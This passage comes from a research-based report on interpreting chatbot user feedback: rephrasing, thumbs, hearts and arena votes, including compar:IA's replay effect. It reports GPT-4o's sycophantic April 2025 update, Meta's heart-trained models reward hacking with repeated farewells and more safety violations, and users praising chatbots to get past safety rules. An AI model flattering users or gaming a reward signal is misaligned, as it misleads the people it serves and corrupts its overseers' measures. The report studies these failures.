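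Users rephrased in 33.1% of cases in the gallery and 44.4% in the assistant's chat. Liang and colleagues argue that people in chat were mostly trying to change the design in front of them, with messages such as "make it bluer" or "try a bolder font". A team that treated rephrasing as a sign of failed search would count these messages as failures and conclude that search worked worse in chat.

This explanation is an inference from how rarely the assistant searched, since Liang and colleagues do not report sorting the messages by purpose. The assistant ran a search for only 0.31% of all requests, including those made in the design editor. Judging from the other published rates, chat seems to have accounted for roughly one request in twenty. Even if every search had come from chat, fewer than a tenth of chat requests would have led to a search, so unsuitable search results can't explain most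 of the rephrasing.

The two interfaces were available at the same time and users chose between them, so they may have brought different tasks to each. The typical gallery search was two words long, while the typical chat request was six. The higher rephrasing rate also applies only to chat. Users of the assistant inside the editor rephrased in 30.6% of cases, slightly less often than gallery users.

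### Splitting one event into two

Liang and colleagues propose replacing the single rephrasing rate with two events:

- A *Search Reformulation* is another attempt to find something after a search has failed to meet the user's need.
- A *Downstream Correction* is a request to change a design, an edit or an answer while keeping the template that the search found.

"Show me something less childish" would usually be a Search Reformulation, and "make the title bigger" a Downstream Correction. Only the Search Reformulation would count against the search system.

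In practice, the proposal separates the two partly by whether the assistant had run a search, so it can mislabel a message when the assistant should have searched but didn't. Suppose someone asks for a birthday invitation template and the assistant mistakenly designs one from scratch. When the user asks again, the system labels the message Downstream Correction because there was no search, although the person wanted a template all along. Liang and colleagues recognise that the assistant may often fail to search when it should, but they cannot yet measure how often.

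The split also leaves some ambiguity about whether the user likes the design. "Make it bluer" could come from someone who loves the layout and is adding a finishing touch, or from someone trying for the fifth time to fix it. That matters little when judging the search system, but a company that wanted to train the assistant to make better designs would need to tell these users apart.

Liang and colleagues would add four fields to the log to connect users' actions to the searches that led to them. In the invented example below, a user asks for an invitation on Monday and downloads it on Tuesday.

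| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| retrieval_id | A unique number for each search | Search 17 |
| returned_asset_ids | Everything the search found, in order, before the assistant picks from it | 40 templates |
| consumed_asset_id | The template that a user or the assistant acts on | Template B, which was twelfth in the list |
| source_retrieval_id | The search that supplied that template | Search 17 |

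With all four fields, an engineer could see that Tuesday's download came from Monday's search and that the assistant had passed over 11 higher-ranked templates. Adobe's current log cannot show this. It starts a new session when users leave the chat to download a design, so the original session looks abandoned.

None of the four fields is in use yet. Liang and colleagues recommend starting with the full list of results, because engineers could then check the quality of a search without waiting to see what the user does. This would help them notice when a search finds nothing useful but the assistant produces a good design anyway. Rephrased requests cannot reveal that failure, because the user has no reason to complain.

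The definition of engagement made an even bigger difference than the choice of interface. The engagement rate in chat ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions counted as meaningful. The higher figure included downloads and actions such as choosing a variation, moving a slider or picking a colour. It matches the gallery's rate per search, so chat appears as engaging as the gallery on this definition but less than a fifth as engaging on the strictest one.

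Adobe's abandonment rate is the share of cases without a meaningful action. In chat it was 59.5%, but it would have been 92.4% under the strictest definition of engagement. Liang and colleagues recommend that companies choose one definition and publish it, although they do not say which actions produced the lowest figure. Adobe also withheld the number of users and sessions, so readers cannot tell how precise these rates are.

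### Learning from what users write next

Follow-up messages are attractive as training data because users can explain in them what was wrong with an answer. Many are easy to interpret. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, separates requests to expand or simplify an answer, such as "can you elaborate more on 2", from messages that repair a misunderstanding, such as "no i mean without using boolean".

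Other messages are harder to classify. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models with real conversations, gives the example of a user who asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for "20 more make them creative", and then for "20 more". It classes the last message as another attempt without feedback. The user may have disliked the second list, or may have liked it enough to want a third.

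Interface changes can affect these messages too. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in its coding tool, Codex, that suggests the user's next message. The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion and can edit it before sending. The feature is on by default for those with access. Accepting a suggested correction is weaker evidence of what the user noticed than typing the same words. If a log stored only the final text, someone reading it could not tell whether the user had typed the correction or accepted it.

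In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether users' follow-up messages can improve a model. They used two public collections of conversations: WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people compare chatbots.

Liu and colleagues first read 109 conversations and marked each message that contained feedback on the previous answer. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 messages they reviewed from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Negative feedback was frequent in later turns and praise was rare. When nearly every message contains feedback, its presence does little to separate good answers from bad ones, so the researchers looked at the content of the messages.

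For their main experiment, the researchers used a language model to find answers that had drawn negative feedback. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote new answers from either the original request alone or the request with the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained smaller models on 20,000 conversations with the new answers.

They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores for Vicuna-7B, one of the small models, after training on WildChat data (higher is better on both tests).

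| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, marked only as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same requests, with the complaint taken into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. The other small model, Mistral-7B, also did much worse on WildBench when its training answers took the complaints into account, scoring 31.8 instead of 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess what the user has left unsaid. That helps when a request is vague, but WildBench requests usually spell out what the user wants, so guessing may make the model follow the instructions less closely.

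Poor detection of complaints may have been part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues checked their automatic method against whole conversations they had labelled themselves, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The experiment therefore used complaints picked out by a fairly crude filter, and better detection might give better results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) takes a more optimistic view. It compares answers a model revised using a person's feedback with answers revised from the conversation alone.

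Praise was also unreliable, and its meaning differed between the two collections. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher average quality than the others, perhaps because users were pleased to see a hard task done well. In the LMSYS conversations, they were of the lowest quality. Many came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further.

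## Thumbs and hearts as training rewards at OpenAI and Meta

In 2025 OpenAI and Meta each described using clicks on a thumbs-up or heart button as a reward signal for a chatbot. These cases test the wider claim that a signal's meaning also depends on its place in the product and on what people use the product for. Neither company reported redesigning the button, so the cases do not show the effect of an interface change.

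### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user jokingly asked for its opinion on opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, New York Times investigation).

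The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the new reward signal from thumbs. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

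Adding a new signal can weaken an old one's influence on training, even if the old signal doesn't change, because training optimizes the combined score. The table shows this for two answers to the question about the cafe.

| Invented scores | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Combined: 70% main, 30% thumbs | 0.68 | 0.69 |

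The primary signal still favours the frank answer by as much as before, but the flattering answer now has the higher total, so training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or say what its primary signal measured. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs, and that GPT-4o could get high scores from it too easily.

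OpenAI had used ChatGPT feedback in training before, but for a narrower purpose. According to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), it used reports of false answers, along with extra labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts. A report of a false answer identifies a particular kind of mistake, whereas a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct, kind, funny or flattering.

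### Why the tests looked good

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour listed it as something to avoid.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. In such tests the company looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model had just been trained to increase one of these measures, thumbs-up ratings. If people sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer flatters them, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and users then give more thumbs-ups in the test. Random assignment can show that the new model caused the extra thumbs-ups, but not that its answers were better.

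The problem did not show up in return visits either. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Staff called the version HH.

The warning came from people who talked to the model themselves. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The New York Times account is hard to reconcile with that. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

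Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward in the April update, so the reward probably made the problem worse rather than starting it.

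### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to trying models early. It also said that problems with a model's personality or honesty could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. These changes make someone more likely to notice a misleading signal, but they don't correct it.

OpenAI has said much less about the thumbs themselves. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness. Neither statement says whether thumbs are still a reward signal, how much they count or how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction.

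In the August post, OpenAI says it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it treats returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had done well on daily returns, so this measure would not have stopped the April launch. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want more visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

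The August post also described a box that ChatGPT had begun showing during long sessions. It asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A click on the second button could mean that the user valued the conversation, appreciated the reminder or wanted to close the box. OpenAI did not say whether it uses these clicks as feedback.

### Thumbs for personal advice

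OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now asked ChatGPT for personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. That could change the meaning of a thumbs-up even if the button stays the same. A user can run code before rating it, but someone who asks whether to leave their partner can usually rate only how the answer feels, because they will not know for months whether the advice was good.

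OpenAI has not published real figures, but an example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. In this example, half of the coding answers and half of the advice are good. Users give a thumbs-up to 4% of good coding answers and 0.5% of bad ones, and to 6% of good advice and 4% of bad advice. If advice makes up 10% of all answers, a thumbs-up is about 5 times as likely after a good answer as after a bad one. If advice grows to 40%, that ratio falls to about 2.5.

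Some evidence comes from Claude, the assistant made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution fantasy or scripting a message to an ex-partner. All three kinds of flagged conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

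The thumbs depended on what users had realised by the time they clicked, since people can't mark an answer down for misleading them until they know that it did. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when the text suggested that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when it suggested that a user had acted against their own values. Users often expressed regret in the latter conversations.

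The comparison is limited because the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A bias in raw thumbs ratings also doesn't always carry over to the finished model. Sharma and colleagues also used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. This did not much change how common potentially harmful answers of this kind were.

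Flagged conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations during the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One possible reason is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people rate answers out of frustration and emotional conversations become a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish this from other explanations, such as users becoming more willing to confide in Claude. If the first explanation is right, improving a model can change who clicks the thumbs buttons and why.

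### Who clicks, and where the button is

Lambert sees a thumbs-down as an obvious way to vent frustration but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answer. Companies have traditionally trained assistants on the judgments of paid raters, who follow written criteria and, unlike a user asking about their own business plan, have no stake in whether the plan is good.

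People rarely rate answers in ordinary use. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 developers using the coding assistant Cider Chat for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings don't show whether the other 99.4% of turns were better or worse than the rated ones.

In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 76% said they had used the thumbs. More than half of those who answered a follow-up question said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This is far more than the Cider Chat figure would suggest, but the survey relied on people's memories and deliberately sought out users who gave feedback. Its comparisons between groups are more useful. Daily users were somewhat more likely to click the thumbs. Among 78 people who had given no feedback, 35% said they didn't know they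 could, which was the most common reason.

A more visible button would therefore bring in new raters, who might use it differently from the old ones. Wikipedia's parent organisation planned to test this in 2012. The feedback form at the end of each article got little use, so the organisation tried adding an "Improve this article" link that stayed in the bottom right corner of the screen. Staff were sure the link would bring in more feedback but did not know how it would affect the quality, according to The Signpost's *Technology report* (2012), which appeared before there were results. Readers who click a link that is always visible may have read less of the article than those who find a form at the end, perhaps only the first paragraph.

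OpenAI has also changed the form that follows a thumbs-down in ChatGPT, from a text box in May 2023 to a list of categories a year later. Cooper and Zafiroglu recorded this change but did not measure its effect. Choosing from a list takes less effort than typing, so the list probably collects more reasons, but users may pick the nearest category even if it doesn't fit.

There is even less evidence on how feedback habits differ between countries. In the survey, people's region was linked to whether they wrote comments, but not noticeably to whether they clicked the thumbs. More than half the respondents lived in Europe and the sample was not representative, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference between countries.

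### Hearts as a way to say goodbye

Meta has published more detail than OpenAI about training on users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do this for about 0.1% of replies. Hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the AI. Users often left one to end a chat warmly.

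This may be partly because messaging apps use the same gesture for reacting to a friend's message. A heart on the last message of a conversation can be a polite way to finish without typing a reply. Han and colleagues call hearts *implicit* feedback, although they also chose them for their "unambiguous sentiment". The sentiment may well be unambiguous, but a heart doesn't show whether the user likes the answer, the chatbot or the conversation.

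Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They labelled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. A reply labelled 0 might have been terrible, or the user might have loved it and not known that hearts existed. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of a million training examples.

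Researchers at Meta chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with new users returning. They measured how the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day related to whether that user was active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much the person had used the chatbot. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

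This is an anchor measure of sorts, but a weak one. People who like chatting with an AI may both leave hearts and come back, even if the replies that earn hearts don't cause them to return. Ten percentage points is also 100 times the average of 0.1%. The most successful model in Meta's later experiment raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. Even if hearts did cause people to return, a rise that small would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, based on the retention figures.

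### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight they gave the heart prediction. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both learned from paid annotators' judgments. They then randomly assigned users to the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
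|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase could be anywhere from 1% to 19%, but the larger one is well beyond what chance would explain.

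According to the paper's summary, the models gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which overstates how well the aggressive version did. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, though the score comes from another reward model with an arbitrary scale, so the percentage doesn't measure how much less useful the answers were. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. This may be partly because users rarely give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, and the reward model had learned to give valid refusals lower scores. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped.

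The models also learned to say goodbye from training data in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. The reward model gave a high score to one reply that answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

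This is reward hacking, and it follows directly from how people used the button. They often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to write farewells. Training on Chai's continuation label would have discouraged farewells instead, because that label marked the last reply of a conversation as bad.

Farewells explain only a small part of the increase. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, their growth from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise hearts by about 2%, compared with the actual 28%. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may really have preferred the cheerful version in those conversations, but the researchers did not ask them and did not report whether more of them came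 back.

### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Before training for hearts, Han and colleagues tested whether their reward model could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. They used it to score ten earlier models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Meta had already compared these models in A/B tests, and none had been trained to earn hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, which would still be strong.

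Han and colleagues conclude that hearts are a "solid proxy for user satisfaction" and that Meta could use the predictions to block models that would please users less. But the correlation compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it supports only the claim that the reward model predicts hearts. If every user left hearts only to say goodbye, a reward model that learned to recognise goodbyes could still achieve a correlation of 0.95, even though a heart would not indicate whether the answer was good. The evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction is their much weaker link with retention.

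In the A/B test, predicted scores rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Hearts also rose for both, and more for the aggressive one. The predictions stayed accurate even while the aggressive version was repeating its goodbyes, a problem the researchers found by reading the replies and counting the word "bye".

They warn that the reward model mainly captures positive tone and that Meta should use it only alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Some of the hearted replies they read were factual answers that users seemed to think were correct, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

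## Streamed and stored answers in a French chatbot arena

Meta's users reacted to one answer at a time, whereas visitors to a *chatbot arena* put the same question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The chatbots are anonymous, so a famous name should not sway the vote. In March 2026, a French arena began displaying some answers all at once instead of gradually, and visitors chose the same text about half as often when it appeared that way.

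The French Ministry of Culture runs the chatbot arena compar:IA with the government's digital directorate. It opened to the public in October 2024. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer side by side, and any follow-up question goes to both. The visitor can give individual answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or finish by voting for one model or declaring the two equal. Optional tags such as "complete", "superficial" and "incorrect" record the reasons. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only afterwards. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 250,000 votes and reactions by February 2026.

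compar:IA uses the votes to publish a ranking of models. The ranking is based on a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. compar:IA also releases the votes as open data that developers can use to train reward models, although the licences for some models' answers forbid this. On its home page, compar:IA tells visitors that their votes can help improve future models. The team surveyed people who had requested the data, and about a third of the 25 who replied had used it to train models.

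Both uses treat a vote as a judgment of what the models wrote. Termignon and colleagues warned that speed might also affect votes, because faster answers "may be perceived as more fluent or reliable". They were right that delivery could affect votes, but the effect was the opposite of the one they described.

### A cache that visitors weren't supposed to notice

Like most chatbots, compar:IA normally *streams* its answers, showing the text as the model writes it. On 16 March 2026, to save money, the site added a cache, a store of earlier answers. When a visitor opened with a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one, choosing separately for each of the two models. It kept up to five answers for each combination of model and prompt, and deleted them if nobody used that combination for 48 hours.

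The developers wanted a replay to look like ordinary streaming. Their code divides a longer stored answer into about fifteen pieces and pauses for 0.2 seconds after each. But a fault in the server cut the pause short whenever the other model produced some text. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same set of prompts. Visitors therefore saw one answer appear in full almost immediately, usually while the other was still streaming.

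*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used the cache as a natural experiment. Delivery and content are usually hard to separate, because long answers take longer to write, difficult questions lead to long answers, and models that reason before answering are both slow and capable. Here they could be separated because, for a given model and prompt, a random draw decided whether a visitor got a streamed answer or a stored one, much as in an A/B test.

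The public data do not record which fresh answers could have been replays, so the researchers inferred this from the logs. They found 11,699 first answers for which a stored alternative should have existed, and 65% of these were replays. The share rose from 42% to 74% in early April, probably because the developers changed a setting, so the analysis compares answers from the same week.

Several checks suggest that the draw worked as intended. Of the replays, 93% matched word for word an earlier answer from the same model, and most of the rest probably matched answers missing from the public data. For the same model and prompt, replays were only about 1% longer than fresh answers. Replays and fresh answers also appeared at similar times of day and went to visitors with similar experience of the site.

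### The same text, streamed and replayed

The main analysis covers 1,005 *decisive* votes, which are votes for one answer rather than a tie. Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. The standard error was 4.4 points, so the true effect is probably between 17 and 34 points. Replays won 22% of the time against fresh answers.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies Chatbot Arena, a larger site similar to compar:IA, and estimates that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Fresh answers on compar:IA beat replays by about the same margin, so visitors who trusted the votes could have mistaken a difference in display for more than a year of progress.

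Chen and colleagues also compared votes on identical texts, using 265 stored answers that had received decisive votes both when streamed to one visitor and when replayed to another. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

This comparison is not fully random, because the site had to stream each answer before it could replay it. The two appearances also had different opponents. But the gap was still about 30 points after the researchers adjusted for the opposing model and the length of its answer. Each answer had the same text both times, so differences in text cannot explain the gap.

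Replays had an even stranger effect on voters' tags. The table shows the effect of a replay on how often voters attached each tag to an answer, relative to the answer beside it.

| Tag | Random draw | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 points | −23.2 points |
| Superficial | +12.7 points | +12.2 points |
| Incorrect | +8.0 points | +7.0 points |

Showing an answer quickly does not make it shorter or less accurate. Stored answers can go out of date, but the penalty in votes was still 24.7 points when the researchers excluded questions that depend on the date. The tags are optional and accompany the vote, so some voters may have picked them to justify their choice. Either way, a developer who read the tags as a list of faults in the text would try to fix faults that weren't there.

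Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a streamed answer on the same screen. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. Visitors therefore liked instant answers less even when both answers appeared instantly. Thumbs can reveal this because they apply to one answer at a time, while a vote between two replays cannot because both have the same disadvantage.

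Replays did not noticeably change how many visitors voted. Most visitors never voted, so the effect looks smaller when measured across all conversations. When both answers were fresh, each won about 11% of all conversations and lost about as many. A replay's win rate was 1.5 percentage points lower, and its loss rate was 2.3 points higher.

The results also come from an unusual set of questions, because only repeated prompts could trigger a replay. The ten most common prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers. Many prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and others were exercises that people pasted in word for word. People who ask an original question about their own work may react differently. The penalty appeared larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), but a direct test showed no clear relationship with length.

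### How replays could affect a ranking

Suppose model A normally beats model B in 70% of decisive votes. If replaying an answer reduces its odds of winning as much as it does between evenly matched models, A would win only about 43% of the votes in which the site replayed its answer and streamed B's. If the site did this in one of every ten contests between them, A's overall share would fall from 70% to about 67%.

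Chen and colleagues do not estimate how far replays moved any model in compar:IA's ranking. Replays made up only about 7% of first answers between March and the end of their data in May, so the typical effect was probably modest. But it would have varied by model, because the site could replay a model's answer only if people kept giving that model the same prompt. For 81% of the eligible answers, visitors had chosen the models themselves instead of letting the site pick a random pair, so models that people often selected by name were probably the most exposed.

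A reward model's training data usually contain the text of two answers and a label for the winner, with no record of how the answers appeared. If a text wins when streamed and loses when replayed, the reward model gets contradictory labels for the same text. It may also learn to give lower scores for some harmless feature of the models whose answers the site replayed most often.

Researchers can exclude replays from the data Chen and colleagues used, because compar:IA marked them. The French Ministry of Culture has since combined the conversations and votes into one dataset. The dataset's description mentions response times but not replays, so someone new to the data may not know there are replays to exclude.

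The developers fixed the server fault in code dated 12 October 2026, so that each answer could stream at its own pace. They wrote in their notes that a slow model had been delaying other visitors' requests, but did not mention votes. Chen and colleagues report no response from compar:IA to their findings.

If the pauses now work, a replay in fifteen pieces should take about three seconds. That is close to the normal speed for the short prompts in the study, but much too fast to read a long answer as it appears. Although the voting button stayed the same, the meaning of compar:IA's votes may therefore have changed at least three times in 2026: when the cache arrived, when replays became more common and when the developers fixed the server. Votes from after October could show whether slower replays remove the penalty.

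### Why instant answers lost

Instant answers did worse than streamed ones, and voters called them incorrect more often. This contradicts the designers' theory that speed would look like competence. It also rules out the simpler idea that people who vote without knowing the models' names judge only the text.

Visible effort is one explanation that does fit. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Ryan Buell and Michael Norton (2011), in which users of simulated travel and dating websites valued the service more when they could watch it working than when they got identical results immediately. Someone who watches a chatbot write an answer may likewise give it credit for the work.

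Another possible explanation is that text is easier to follow when it appears gradually, while people skim a block that arrives all at once. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed people the same AI-written texts at different speeds and found that speed had a small effect on how they judged the quality. The highest-rated speed was slightly faster than average reading speed, and people also found it the most comfortable.

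The compar:IA data cannot separate these two explanations, but the difference matters when correcting the votes. If visitors are rewarding effort, they are making a mistake, because the model did the same work to write the stored answer. If text that appears instantly is harder to read, the vote may accurately reflect a worse experience, even though it is misleading about the model. An arena that ranks models by their writing should remove the effect in both cases, but one that ranks whole services might want to keep the effect of readability.

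Chen and colleagues suggest showing people the same answer at the same pace, but telling half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. This should weaken the effect if people are rewarding effort, but not if gradual text is easier to read.

Familiarity could also have an effect. A class of students asking the same question might see the same stored answer on several screens, and people may be less impressed by a text they have already read. The random draw cannot rule this out, because stored answers are always the older ones.

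The fresh answer also tended to finish last, which might have given it an advantage. The researchers checked this in pairs where both answers streamed, and the answer that took longer for its length was no more likely to win.

### Waiting for a streamed answer

That check was part of a larger study of waiting. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found that people considered a chatbot's answers more thoughtful when the answers took 9 or 20 seconds to begin than when they took 2. If people voted in the same way, an arena would favour slow models.

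Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were fresh. The median answer took 20 seconds from request to last word. They calculated how slow each answer was compared with others of similar length from the same model in the same month.

Even this measure could reflect something about the question, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only slowness caused by congestion. They measured this by how slow the same model was for *other* visitors on the same day. A busy provider slows everyone's answers, whatever they ask, so this variation should have little to do with the quality of a particular answer.

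Across 80,205 decisive votes, a longer wait did not detectably raise an answer's chance of winning. An estimate based on congestion put the effect of doubling the time an answer took between −5.4 and +1.4 points, which rules out a large increase but not a moderate decrease. Another version of the analysis, which accounted less fully for which model appeared on the left, found a decrease of about 4.6 points.

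The result does not contradict the laboratory experiment, because the delays were different. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and then streamed the answer at a steady pace, whereas congestion lengthened the whole process.

Slow answers did make visitors less likely to continue, though this effect did not appear in the votes. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait reduced this share by 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based only on congestion was similar but less certain. Most of the drop came from very long waits. Visitors were about as likely to continue when answers took 40 seconds as when they took 10, but 3.6 points less likely in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was nearly two minutes.

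A vote only compares two models, so it cannot measure the harm of delay when both are slow. A site could become so slow that many visitors gave up, and its ranking of the models might stay the same.

compar:IA's visitors know that they are testing chatbots, so the researchers also examined 4.4 million replies in WildChat, the collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Users sent another message after 39% of replies. A doubling of the wait reduced this by about one point, whether the estimate used all variation in speed or only congestion. However, the evidence was strongest for the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4 and other newer models, the estimate based on congestion was slightly positive and too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

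Delays also shortened conversations in the Chai app. A training label based on whether the user continues, like the one Chai tried, can therefore underrate a good answer just because it arrived slowly on a busy day.

### Formatting and the choice of buttons

Delivery and formatting are among the features of an arena's screen that may influence votes. Formatting depends partly on the site. A chatbot usually marks bold text with asterisks, and the site can show the text in bold, remove the asterisks or leave them in.

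*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 decisive French-language votes from compar:IA. Answers with more bold text were more likely to win, even after the study adjusted for the models, answer length, vocabulary and other features. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The study did not adjust for whether the site had streamed or replayed an answer.

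compar:IA already corrects its public ranking for length and formatting, and visitors can switch the correction off. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without the correction and first with it. Mistral Medium 2508 moved in the other direction, from second to 28th. A reader who sees only one of these rankings could come away with a very different idea of which model people prefer.

The corrected ranking may not be more accurate. Better models may use headings and bold text because these make answers clearer, in which case the correction discounts part of what made their answers good. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of models' abilities. The corrected ranking matched all seven slightly less well than the uncorrected one, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

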